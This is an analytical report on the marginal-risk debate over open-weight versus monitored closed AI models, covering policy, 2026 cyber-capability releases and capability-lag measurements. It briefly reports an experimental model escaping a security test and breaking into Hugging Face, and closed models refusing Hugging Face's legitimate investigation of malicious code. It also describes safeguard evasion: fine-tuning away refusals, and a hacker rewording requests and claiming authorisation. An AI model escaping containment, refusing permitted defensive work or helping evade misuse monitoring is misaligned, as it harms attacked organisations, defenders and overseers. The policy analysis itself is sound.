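# Do open-weight AI models make it pointless to monitor closed ones? The marginal-risk debate

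## What marginal risk means: the 2024 framework and the US government report

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers used to turn a user's request into an answer. Developers release such models in two main ways. Some keep the weights on their own servers and let people send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the service. These are closed models, and the best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT. Other developers publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. These are open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 2 and DeepSeek's R1.

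With API-level monitoring, a company can inspect the requests and answers that pass through its closed model's service, then refuse requests or ban accounts. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer, so some people argue that monitoring closed models only moves attackers to open ones. Judging this argument requires working out what one kind of model adds when the other already exists. The usual tool is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. The idea's current form comes from an academic paper and a US government report, both from 2024.

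### Access and possession

A closed provider holds the only copy of its model, which gives it several ways to limit misuse. Every request reaches its servers, so it can look for patterns of abuse and trace them to an account. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests and put filters in front of it. Users sometimes get around these safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's refusals, but they cannot remove the safeguards. When staff find a flaw, they fix it once for all users. If the model proves more dangerous than expected, the provider can withdraw it.

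A developer that publishes weights gives up nearly all of this control. The US government report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), cites an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 to train away the safety features of the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 while keeping its performance. The developer also can't withdraw a model once it has been released. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass copies directly to one another, so there is no central copy to take down. A developer can still publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the correction works only where the people running the model choose to adopt it. That framework comes from Concordia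 AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

### The framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

In February 2024, the debate over open models contained many warnings but few comparisons. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why the two sides kept talking past each other. Most of the paper's 25 authors were academics, but some worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which build or distribute open models.

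They begin with five properties that set open models apart:

- Access is broader. A developer may limit who can download the weights, but such limits are hard to enforce. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers only, and the weights soon leaked.
- Users can customise the model much more freely, which includes training away its refusals. Closed models that allow fine-tuning (further training on a user's own examples) have a similar weakness.
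- Users can adapt and run the model on their own hardware. A hospital can keep patient records in the building, and an attacker can keep prompts private.
- The developer cannot rescind access once copies are in circulation.
- The developer cannot monitor or moderate use.

How much monitoring is possible depends on where the open model runs. On a personal computer or a privately owned cluster, only the user sees how the model is used. On a general cloud service such as Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, the customer rents machines and installs the model, and the developer still sees nothing by default. A dedicated host such as Together or Amazon Bedrock runs the model itself and sells access to it. The host knows which model each customer is using, so Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with hosts. An attacker who uses an open model through a host may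 therefore still be observed.

The framework has six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. Spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent emails tailored to their victims, illustrates how the steps work.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, how it would happen, who would attempt it and with what resources. A lone fraudster and a state agency would go about spear phishing differently.
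2. Establish the existing risk, leaving open models out. People fell for tailored emails before language models could write them, and the analyst needs to know how often and at what cost.
3. Establish the existing defences, again without open models. Email services already filter suspicious messages, and laws punish fraud.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If the filters catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it, cheaper writing may add little. If open models help attackers past the filters, they add more.
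5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new. They can improve old defences or build fresh ones, sometimes with the same open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve, how quickly attackers will adopt them and whether new defences will work.

The estimate of marginal risk depends mostly on the baseline the analyst subtracts at the fourth step. An open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, which sounds alarming if the baseline is having no source at all. The model adds much less to web search, because the same facts are online. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding this information. A third baseline is a closed model with safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed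 release is inherently safer, and want analysts to examine how well an API's safeguards hold.

That warning implies that the worse a closed model's safeguards are, the less risk an open release adds. A finding of low marginal risk against a closed baseline can therefore mean either that the open model is fairly harmless or that the closed model's safeguards are weak.

### Two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for one of them, automated vulnerability detection, which is the use of software to find security holes in other software. Attackers already had tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program masses of odd inputs until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing defences. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the work with open models.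 They also doubted that a closed provider could do much to prevent it, since security staff routinely search code for holes and a provider would struggle to tell their requests from an attacker's. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same piece of faulty code, both models identified the flaw. Defenders could also use language models to extend their own fuzzing and to explain malware.

This conclusion applied to the models of early 2024, and a lack of known attacks is weak evidence about a technology that new. It also rested on two explicit assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The conclusion did not cover hacking in general, and the paper said that writing malware needs a separate analysis.

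The other case was digitally altered intimate imagery, sexual pictures of real people made without their consent. This abuse also predates open models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with cruder techniques. But open image models expanded what an unskilled person could do. Once someone has fine-tuned a model to depict a particular person and shared it, others can use it without expertise. A closed provider can block such requests, but users of an open model can easily remove its filters. The authors could point to incidents with real victims, and they judged the marginal risk considerable.

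Defending against this abuse also looked hard. Many of these image models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so stopping their spread is not generally feasible, and the ones already released will stay in use however safe later models become. The remaining options are to act against models built specifically for this abuse and against the sites and accounts that distribute the pictures.

The verdicts differ largely because of what closed models will already do for an attacker. A closed image service can recognise and refuse a request to undress a named person, so an open model gives the attacker something they couldn't easily get otherwise. A closed language model will often help look for bugs, and in 2024 open models added nothing obviously new to that.

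### What the earlier studies lacked

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different risk, against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. A 2023 study of biological weapons, by Gopal and colleagues, identified the threat clearly but did not compare the model with information on the internet or examine whether users could jailbreak closed models for the same purpose. Musser's study of disinformation, also from 2023, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of spreading it, which may well be larger.

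Only the study by Thiel and colleagues, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, covered every step. As a baseline, it found that less than 1 per cent of the material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. It traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and assessed the available defences and their weaknesses.

Kapoor and colleagues say that the gaps in the six earlier studies make them insufficient on their own to show an increase in risk, but do not make them wrong. The gaps also don't show that the risk is small. Both supporters and opponents of restricting open models can cite this result, depending on who they think should carry the burden of proof.

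The paper acknowledges several limits. Its framework cannot be used to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit or count what society loses when a developer holds a model back. It covers known kinds of misuse, not dangers that nobody has foreseen. It can show that a model developer and a social media company should act together, but it cannot make them do so. The paper also leaves out scenarios in which AI systems themselves seize control.

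### The NTIA report of July 2024

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which called for a report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights, along with policy recommendations. The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report that July.

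NTIA adopted marginal risk as its test and made it stricter. To count, a risk had to be greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater for large models than for small models or technologies such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases and exceed the risk from open models already in circulation. This last condition makes sense for a government deciding what to restrict, since it cannot recall old models, but it means that each release raises the baseline for judging the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one even when each release looks acceptable by itself. NTIA addressed the simplest form of this mistake by saying that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

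The agency concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended against restricting open weights for the time being, for several reasons. A ban would cut off research needed to settle the question, including safety research. It could drive investment and talent abroad, and the risk would remain if other countries kept releasing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. A badly drafted rule could also fail to cover the models that pose the risk. The order covered models with at least "tens of billions" of parameters, which NTIA read as a floor of 10 billion. The models people use to make abusive sexual images, the clearest marginal risk in the 2024 paper, are well below that size.

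Instead of restrictions, NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. The government would conduct audits and research, and keep a list of specific risks, each with indicators and thresholds fixed in advance. It would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. If it acted, it could restrict weights or take measures elsewhere, such as controlling dangerous materials. An appendix shows the method on an invented case, a language model that helps people build a weapon. One scale shows who can use the help, from specialists with doctorates to the average person. The other shows where the materials can be bought, from heavily regulated suppliers to the local shop. If only people with doctorates can use the help, and only with heavily regulated materials, the suggested response is to do nothing. If the average person can use it, restricting the models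 becomes an option, even where the materials are heavily regulated. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

Proof that an open model is dangerous may arrive only after its release, when nobody can take it back. NTIA therefore treated the best closed models as leading indicators, since open models will probably match their current capabilities within months or years. It called this interval the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it. On this view, the capability lag, the time an open model takes to match a closed one, is the time available for preparing defences.

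Commenters disagreed about how long open models took to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI said six months to a year for models matching OpenAI's. Stability AI, which releases open models, said the lag had shrunk from about 28 months for an early pair of language models to about eight months for Meta's Llama 2 to rival OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Meta said no general estimate was possible, and EleutherAI said the lag depended on funding, which a few rich backers could withdraw at will. These were short submissions from interested parties, and they did not all measure the same thing. By November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag at under a year and shrinking.

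### After January 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for NTIA's recommendations. The recommendations had no legal force of their own.

The federal government resumed testing in a different form in 2026. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) by 新华网 (Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency), an order that Trump signed in June allowed the government to access certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a framework for the tests. Developers would submit models voluntarily, and the tests would cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, also reported that open-weight models from US companies were exempt. The exemption may have been short-lived, since PYMNTS's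 *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported on 13 August that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in the testing.

Testing closed models first is close to what NTIA had in mind, if someone uses the results to prepare for equally capable open models. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone does because, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it.

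Comparison with a baseline has become more common among researchers, though it is hard to say how common. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares the company's open-weight model gpt-oss with three existing open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of the closed model o3 that does not refuse requests. That version represents the most an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. This is the kind of comparison that the 2024 framework calls for, but using o3 without refusals treats the closed model's safeguards as if they had failed completely, and so gives the lowest estimate of the risk that gpt-oss adds. If monitoring stops some attackers from misusing o3, gpt-oss adds more risk than this estimate shows.

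Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most evaluations still fail to measure models systematically against baselines. They cite a January 2025 report for this, so the claim is weak evidence about practice since then. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 survey by Casper and colleagues, says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones, and cites the 2024 paper on this point.

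### Turning the subtraction round

Marginal risk is the risk that open models add when closed models already exist. The value of monitoring closed models depends instead on how much harm it still prevents when open models are available.

A toy calculation shows what the answer depends on. All the numbers are invented. Suppose 100 people each try once to misuse a closed model, and every successful attempt does the same harm. Monitoring blocks 60 of them. Of those 60, 30 give up and 30 switch to an open model that is half as useful for their purpose, so that each does half the harm. The 30 who switch cause as much harm as 15 full attempts, and monitoring has prevented the harm of the other 45:

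60 − (30 × ½) = 45

If all 60 had switched to the weaker model, monitoring would have prevented the harm of 30 attempts. If only 30 had switched but the open model had served them equally well, the figure would again be 30. As long as the open model is no better than the closed one, the figure falls to zero only if every blocked user switches and the open model serves them all equally well.

The same numbers give the open model's marginal risk. Without the open model, monitoring would have prevented the harm of 60 attempts, so the open model adds the harm of 15. If monitoring had blocked only 10 people and the same proportions had switched, the open model would have added the harm of 2.5. Better monitoring of closed models therefore raises the marginal risk of open ones, even when the open models haven't changed.

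These quantities are hard to measure in practice. A provider knows which account it banned but usually not where the user went next. An open model's usefulness also depends on the task. For making altered intimate images, a model that fits on a phone is good enough, so a blocked user loses almost nothing by switching to one. For an attack that only the most capable models can assist, an open model that is a year behind may be useless until open models catch up.

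The sum also leaves out what a provider learns from the users it blocks. Before banning someone, the provider has seen what they asked for and how they tried to get it, and it can use that information to improve its defences or warn others. It would still have that information even if all 60 of its blocked users had moved to an open model and lost nothing. Tse and colleagues suggest that open-model developers use abuse on comparable closed services to infer what people are doing with downloaded models, although they add that such indirect signals do not close the gap in visibility.

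## The arguments for and against relying on monitoring

Much of the dispute since April 2026 has been about hacking. That month the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, calls it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish by itself. By late summer the Chinese company Z.ai had published the weights of a model with similar skills. The two sides disagree about what a provider still gains by monitoring the users of closed models.

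### The case that monitoring buys little

Joshua Saxe (2026), who has had a long career in cybersecurity, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on services where dedicated teams watch for and block them. He thinks they have little need to, because open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. An attacker can also remove an open model's refusals and train it further for hacking, which can make it more useful than a closed model.

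Saxe still wants closed models monitored, but he objects to restricting who may use them. He wants companies to offer their models' best cyber capabilities widely, with monitoring and rapid response, because he expects them to help defenders more than attackers. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he says he would support locking down a model if the evidence justified it. He also wants American companies to release stronger open models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but thinks it more dangerous for Western servers to run on models that China indirectly controls.

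His premise implies that monitoring achieves more than the slogan "attackers just go elsewhere" suggests. If attackers avoid the best closed models because those models are monitored, monitoring is already keeping them from using those models, which matters for as long as the open substitutes are worse.

Some attackers use closed models despite the monitoring. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker got what he wanted by rewording the request less aggressively and stressing that he had authorisation, so the monitoring barely slowed him down.

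Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on tightening security. He doesn't treat the case as proof that safeguards are useless. A hacker's requests look like those of a hired security tester, and only the user's intent separates them. A provider that checks who its customers are has some of the missing context. But an attacker can split a task among several models so that no provider sees all of it.

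Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open language models, went further in early October 2026, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a step change. His evidence was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which he considers the first open model to reach Mythos's level. More than a month after its weights were released, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

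A wave of critical software vulnerabilities and reported hacks followed. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by the earlier post but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive change in how software companies work. He still thought that finding a flaw was only one step towards doing harm. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox, but an attacker would still need to plant the page where victims would visit it.

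Lambert's retreat doesn't account for the months that selected defenders had already spent using Mythos Preview to find flaws when GLM-5.3 came out. If Mythos had been released openly in April, attackers would have had the same ability before defenders had done any of that work. So a quiet September is only weak evidence that an open release in April would have been quiet too.

Critics of restriction most like to cite the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Fable 5 was the public model, and Mythos 5 was a version for vetted organisations without its cybersecurity safeguards. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.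 The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) reports that Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2 by 16 June. So four days after the order took two monitored models offline, anyone could download a strong unmonitored one.

The order probably didn't prompt the release, since Z.ai had announced GLM-5.2 the week before without releasing its weights. GLM-5.2 also didn't replace what Anthropic had switched off. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) compares its abilities with those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the order left Opus 4.8 available. The suspension was also short. Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The episode shows that a government can restrict a closed model and leave open ones untouched. It provides little evidence about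 whether monitoring works, because the order cut off the monitored users along with everyone else.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have access to advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers should not control them, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Z.ai promised to audit selected open-source projects. It delayed releasing the weights by about two weeks for safety checks and reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users.

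An incident that summer supported Z.ai's argument. An experimental OpenAI model escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Hugging Face explains that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face completed the investigation with its own copy of GLM-5.2.

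Closed providers can address this by approving defenders in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. That helps a large company more than a volunteer who maintains free software and has never applied for approval. Z.ai's own compromise has the opposite problem, since Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques usually got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3.

Some people who worry far more about AI than Lambert does also doubt that developers' controls will be enough. *AI researchers and executives continue to underestimate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the defences that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed against dangerous AI. It argues that nearly all of them fail for open models because they assume that bad actors won't have the weights. The post shares Lambert's view of how little a closed provider can control, but not his view of how much danger follows.

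### The case that monitoring protects

Closed developers mostly argue that restricting access gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues say the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar case in *The Defender's Window*, a post of 17 August 2026. Earlier that year, OpenAI had begun releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. Open models had followed a few months behind, and Brockman urged organisations to secure themselves before the next open model arrived. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also proposes giving approved defenders the strongest tools before attackers use such tools at scale.

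Approved customers get a head start because the developer withholds the model from everyone else, which it can do only while it keeps the weights private. Once a version goes on public sale, monitoring protects that head start by making it harder for unapproved customers to get the same help from it.

Finding flaws early helps only if someone fixes them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Anthropic had told open-source projects about an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities, and that the projects had patched only 75 by 22 May. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough.

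Anthropic and OpenAI also sell closed models, so they gain when customers distrust open ones. Brockman's advice to defenders includes using OpenAI's coding agent and its vetted-access scheme, although he says that plenty of competing tools exist. The independent developer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, points out Anthropic's financial motive but agrees with its warning. Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run both kinds of model, wants more open American models. Z.ai wants customers for its alternative to Mythos.

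Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* gives the best account of the obstacles monitoring creates for attackers, though Saxe thinks those obstacles are now gone. Attackers who used a closed model for hacking had to keep setting up fake accounts and finding prompts that got past refusals. The provider also logged everything, so anyone who discovered the operation later could learn its methods and targets. Saxe believes this helped to limit attackers' use of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) in the nine months before GLM-5.2. With GLM-5.2, an attacker could run a capable agent privately on eight high-end chips.

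This is a concession that monitoring worked, at least for a while. How much of an obstacle remains depends on the attacker. Someone without the hardware to run an open model has to buy it, rent it or use a host that may be monitoring them. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to open models, which would spare their customers these difficulties but require them to trust a criminal with their logs. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle as it gets cheaper. jyn puts the cost of running GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, at roughly $5,000 to $15,000. Skill is scarcer than hardware. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios in June that attackers' ability to use AI at scale had not caught up with their desire to do so.

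Police action against criminal software gives a rough idea of how hard it is for attackers to switch tools. Uren writes that police disrupted Bumblebee, a service for delivering malware, in May 2024, but it was back by October. After other takedowns, criminals moved to Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords and other data, until police disrupted it too in November 2025. The security company Proofpoint found that the criminals still had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks around new tools. But police were able to go after the replacement, and nobody can do that to an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

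Monitoring also helps providers learn how people misuse their models. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a policy that *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says hurts its relationship with customers. To explain how hackers direct teams of AI agents, Saxe cites two reports in which Anthropic documented such operations. No provider can write such a report about an open-weight model that people run on their own hardware, because it cannot see how they use it.

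Such reports cover only the attackers a provider notices. Outside researchers reconstructed the campaign against the 14 companies from the hacker's working files, which he had left on a compromised server along with a résumé giving his full name. Providers' accounts of misuse probably cover careless attackers better than careful ones, who have better reasons to use an open model.

The last advantage is the power to repair or withdraw a model. Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not seem possible for any provider at present. It therefore tries to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and relies on monitoring as the last layer to catch the ones that succeed. Withdrawal can be fast. The letter containing the June order reached Anthropic at 5.21 in the afternoon, and the company announced the shutdown the same day. But defenders lost the models too. The Stimson Center's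 *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, about the limits on Mythos, calls the current approach to restriction excessive and probably bad for security in the long run.

Monitoring can be worth having even if it misses many attackers. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, October 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues study how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments may contribute to a terrorist attack using cyber, biological or chemical means. If an attack requires several things to go wrong, monitoring a service might still give someone a chance to interrupt it. This is a weaker claim than saying that monitoring keeps dangerous abilities from attackers, and much easier to defend.

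### Restricting releases or using the delay

People who value the head start disagree about what to do with it. One approach is to control who gets powerful models, as the June order did for closed ones. The White House's reported plan to test open models as well is a milder step. It would apply only once they reached the cyber abilities of Mythos, according to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall he doubts restriction can work, because limits on American developers are unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from obtaining similar models.

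In 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide spread. She argued that governments should use this period to make society more resilient, since they are unlikely to prevent the spread for long. Her buffer is similar to what NTIA called the policymaking runway. On this view, monitoring only has to keep attackers from using the newest models until defenders have caught up.

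The developer jyn reaches a similar position from practical experience. Jyn argues that banning the GLM-5.3-flash weights would do little good, because copies would reappear on file-sharing sites and another laboratory would soon release an equally capable model. Instead, jyn says, developers of closed models should limit their strongest models to approved users, and governments should pay for security work and set deadlines for fixing flaws.

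Nobody knows in advance how long the buffer will last. On 24 June Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, warned that advanced cyber abilities could reach open models within seven to ten months, according to Converge Digest (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and by 29 September Clinton's colleagues were writing that open models with these abilities had arrived. A hospital that had planned its repairs around Clinton's estimate would have been late.

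In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander separates threats that people can see developing from threats that stay hidden until it is too late. He expects criminals with open models to do billions of dollars of damage, but he also expects people to see it happening and be able to respond. He thinks waiting would be folly if a superintelligent AI could conceal its intentions until it was able to take over. One could therefore accept a policy of adapting to harm as it appears for hacking and still reject it for a danger that gives no warning.

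Others would intervene at points that don't depend on which model is used. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone trying to make a biological weapon might need regardless of which model advised them. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is one possible chokepoint, but jyn doubts that restricting it would help much, because a ban on selling powerful chips or large memory would extend the time available only a little and couldn't affect machines people already own.

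### The moving baseline

Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator accepts any model that raises expected harm by no more than 5 per cent above the current level. Ten releases that each add the full 5 per cent would raise the level by 63 per cent, although every release passed the test. Open and closed developers now take turns releasing models in quick succession. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the two kinds of model as advancing "in a tight loop", and Lambert's timeline in *Open Language Models* (2026) puts Z.ai's GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in February, June and August of the same year.

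Closed developers use the same reasoning about their own models. In its June statement, Anthropic said that the abilities shown in the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 were widely available from other models, including GPT-5.5. It also said that its safeguards reduced Fable's risks to a level comparable with models already in use across the industry. The argument is a reasonable reply to that order, since withdrawing Fable could not remove an ability that people could get elsewhere. But if each company measures its risks against the others', nobody is responsible for the level of risk they have reached together.

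A model's result on the marginal-risk test also depends heavily on what was released before it. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. An equally capable open model released a month later would add almost nothing by the same measure, even if it were just as dangerous.

Safety frameworks, which set out how AI companies will handle dangerous abilities, can turn this reasoning into a rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions were that OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

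There is a good argument for such a clause. Safeguards can hinder honest users, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to help it. If attackers can get the same ability elsewhere without restrictions, a company that keeps every restriction burdens those users and may prevent very little harm. A rule that ignored competitors entirely could leave defenders with worse tools than attackers.

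But the clause makes one company's precautions depend on the least careful of its serious rivals. An open-weight release could trigger the clause permanently. The company also judges for itself whether the conditions are met, and its check on overall risk starts from a level the rival has just raised. As the toy calculation showed, a rival's release doesn't by itself make monitoring worthless.

One remedy is to measure both marginal risk and total risk. Marginal risk is useful for judging whether stopping a particular release would help, since blocking a tenth model does nothing about the nine already released. But it can't show whether the total risk has become unacceptable. To judge that, a government needs a fixed reference point, such as the thresholds that NTIA wanted to set in advance.

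### Four questions of fact

The two sides would still weigh freedom, privacy and concentrated power differently if they agreed on all the evidence. But much of their quarrel over monitoring turns on four things that people can investigate:

- **How long is the lag?** The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, estimated in 2026 that the best open model trailed the closed frontier in cyber abilities by four to seven months. A shorter lag leaves monitoring less to protect.
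- **How strong are the safeguards?** If closed models give way to a politely reworded request, attackers have little reason to leave, and the provider's main remaining advantage is what it can learn from them.
- **Which models do attackers choose?** Saxe expects serious attackers to avoid closed services, while the hacker whom Uren describes was content to use them.
- **What do defenders do with the time?** A delay of six months helps a company that patches its systems in one month. A company that takes a year will still be exposed when the open model arrives.

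## How far open models lag, and how well safeguards hold

Testers measure the capability lag by giving open and closed models the same tasks, finding the closed model whose score the newest open model matches, and counting the months between their release dates. Most public measurements are of hacking ability, and in 2026 most of them put the lag at four to seven months.

### The UK institute's tests

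The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The first test was a set of 70 tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as attacking a website or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

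The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which lagged by more than that on the network attack.

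AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. It treats the network attacks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it had fewer of them. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results apply more to weakly protected companies than to well-run ones. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

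The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run against the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which helps if the model occasionally succeeds but not if there is a step it can never complete. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

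### Why the estimates differ

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, reached a similar figure with a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines scores from several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale and places each model on it. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) places GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's own scale for cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a lag for general ability. Another study estimated, with help from ten professionals, how long each of 291 hacking tasks would take a person. 4o4-ai, a website that reposts the newsletter Import AI, gives the study's result for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model.

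| Source | Open model | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several benchmarks | About 4 months |
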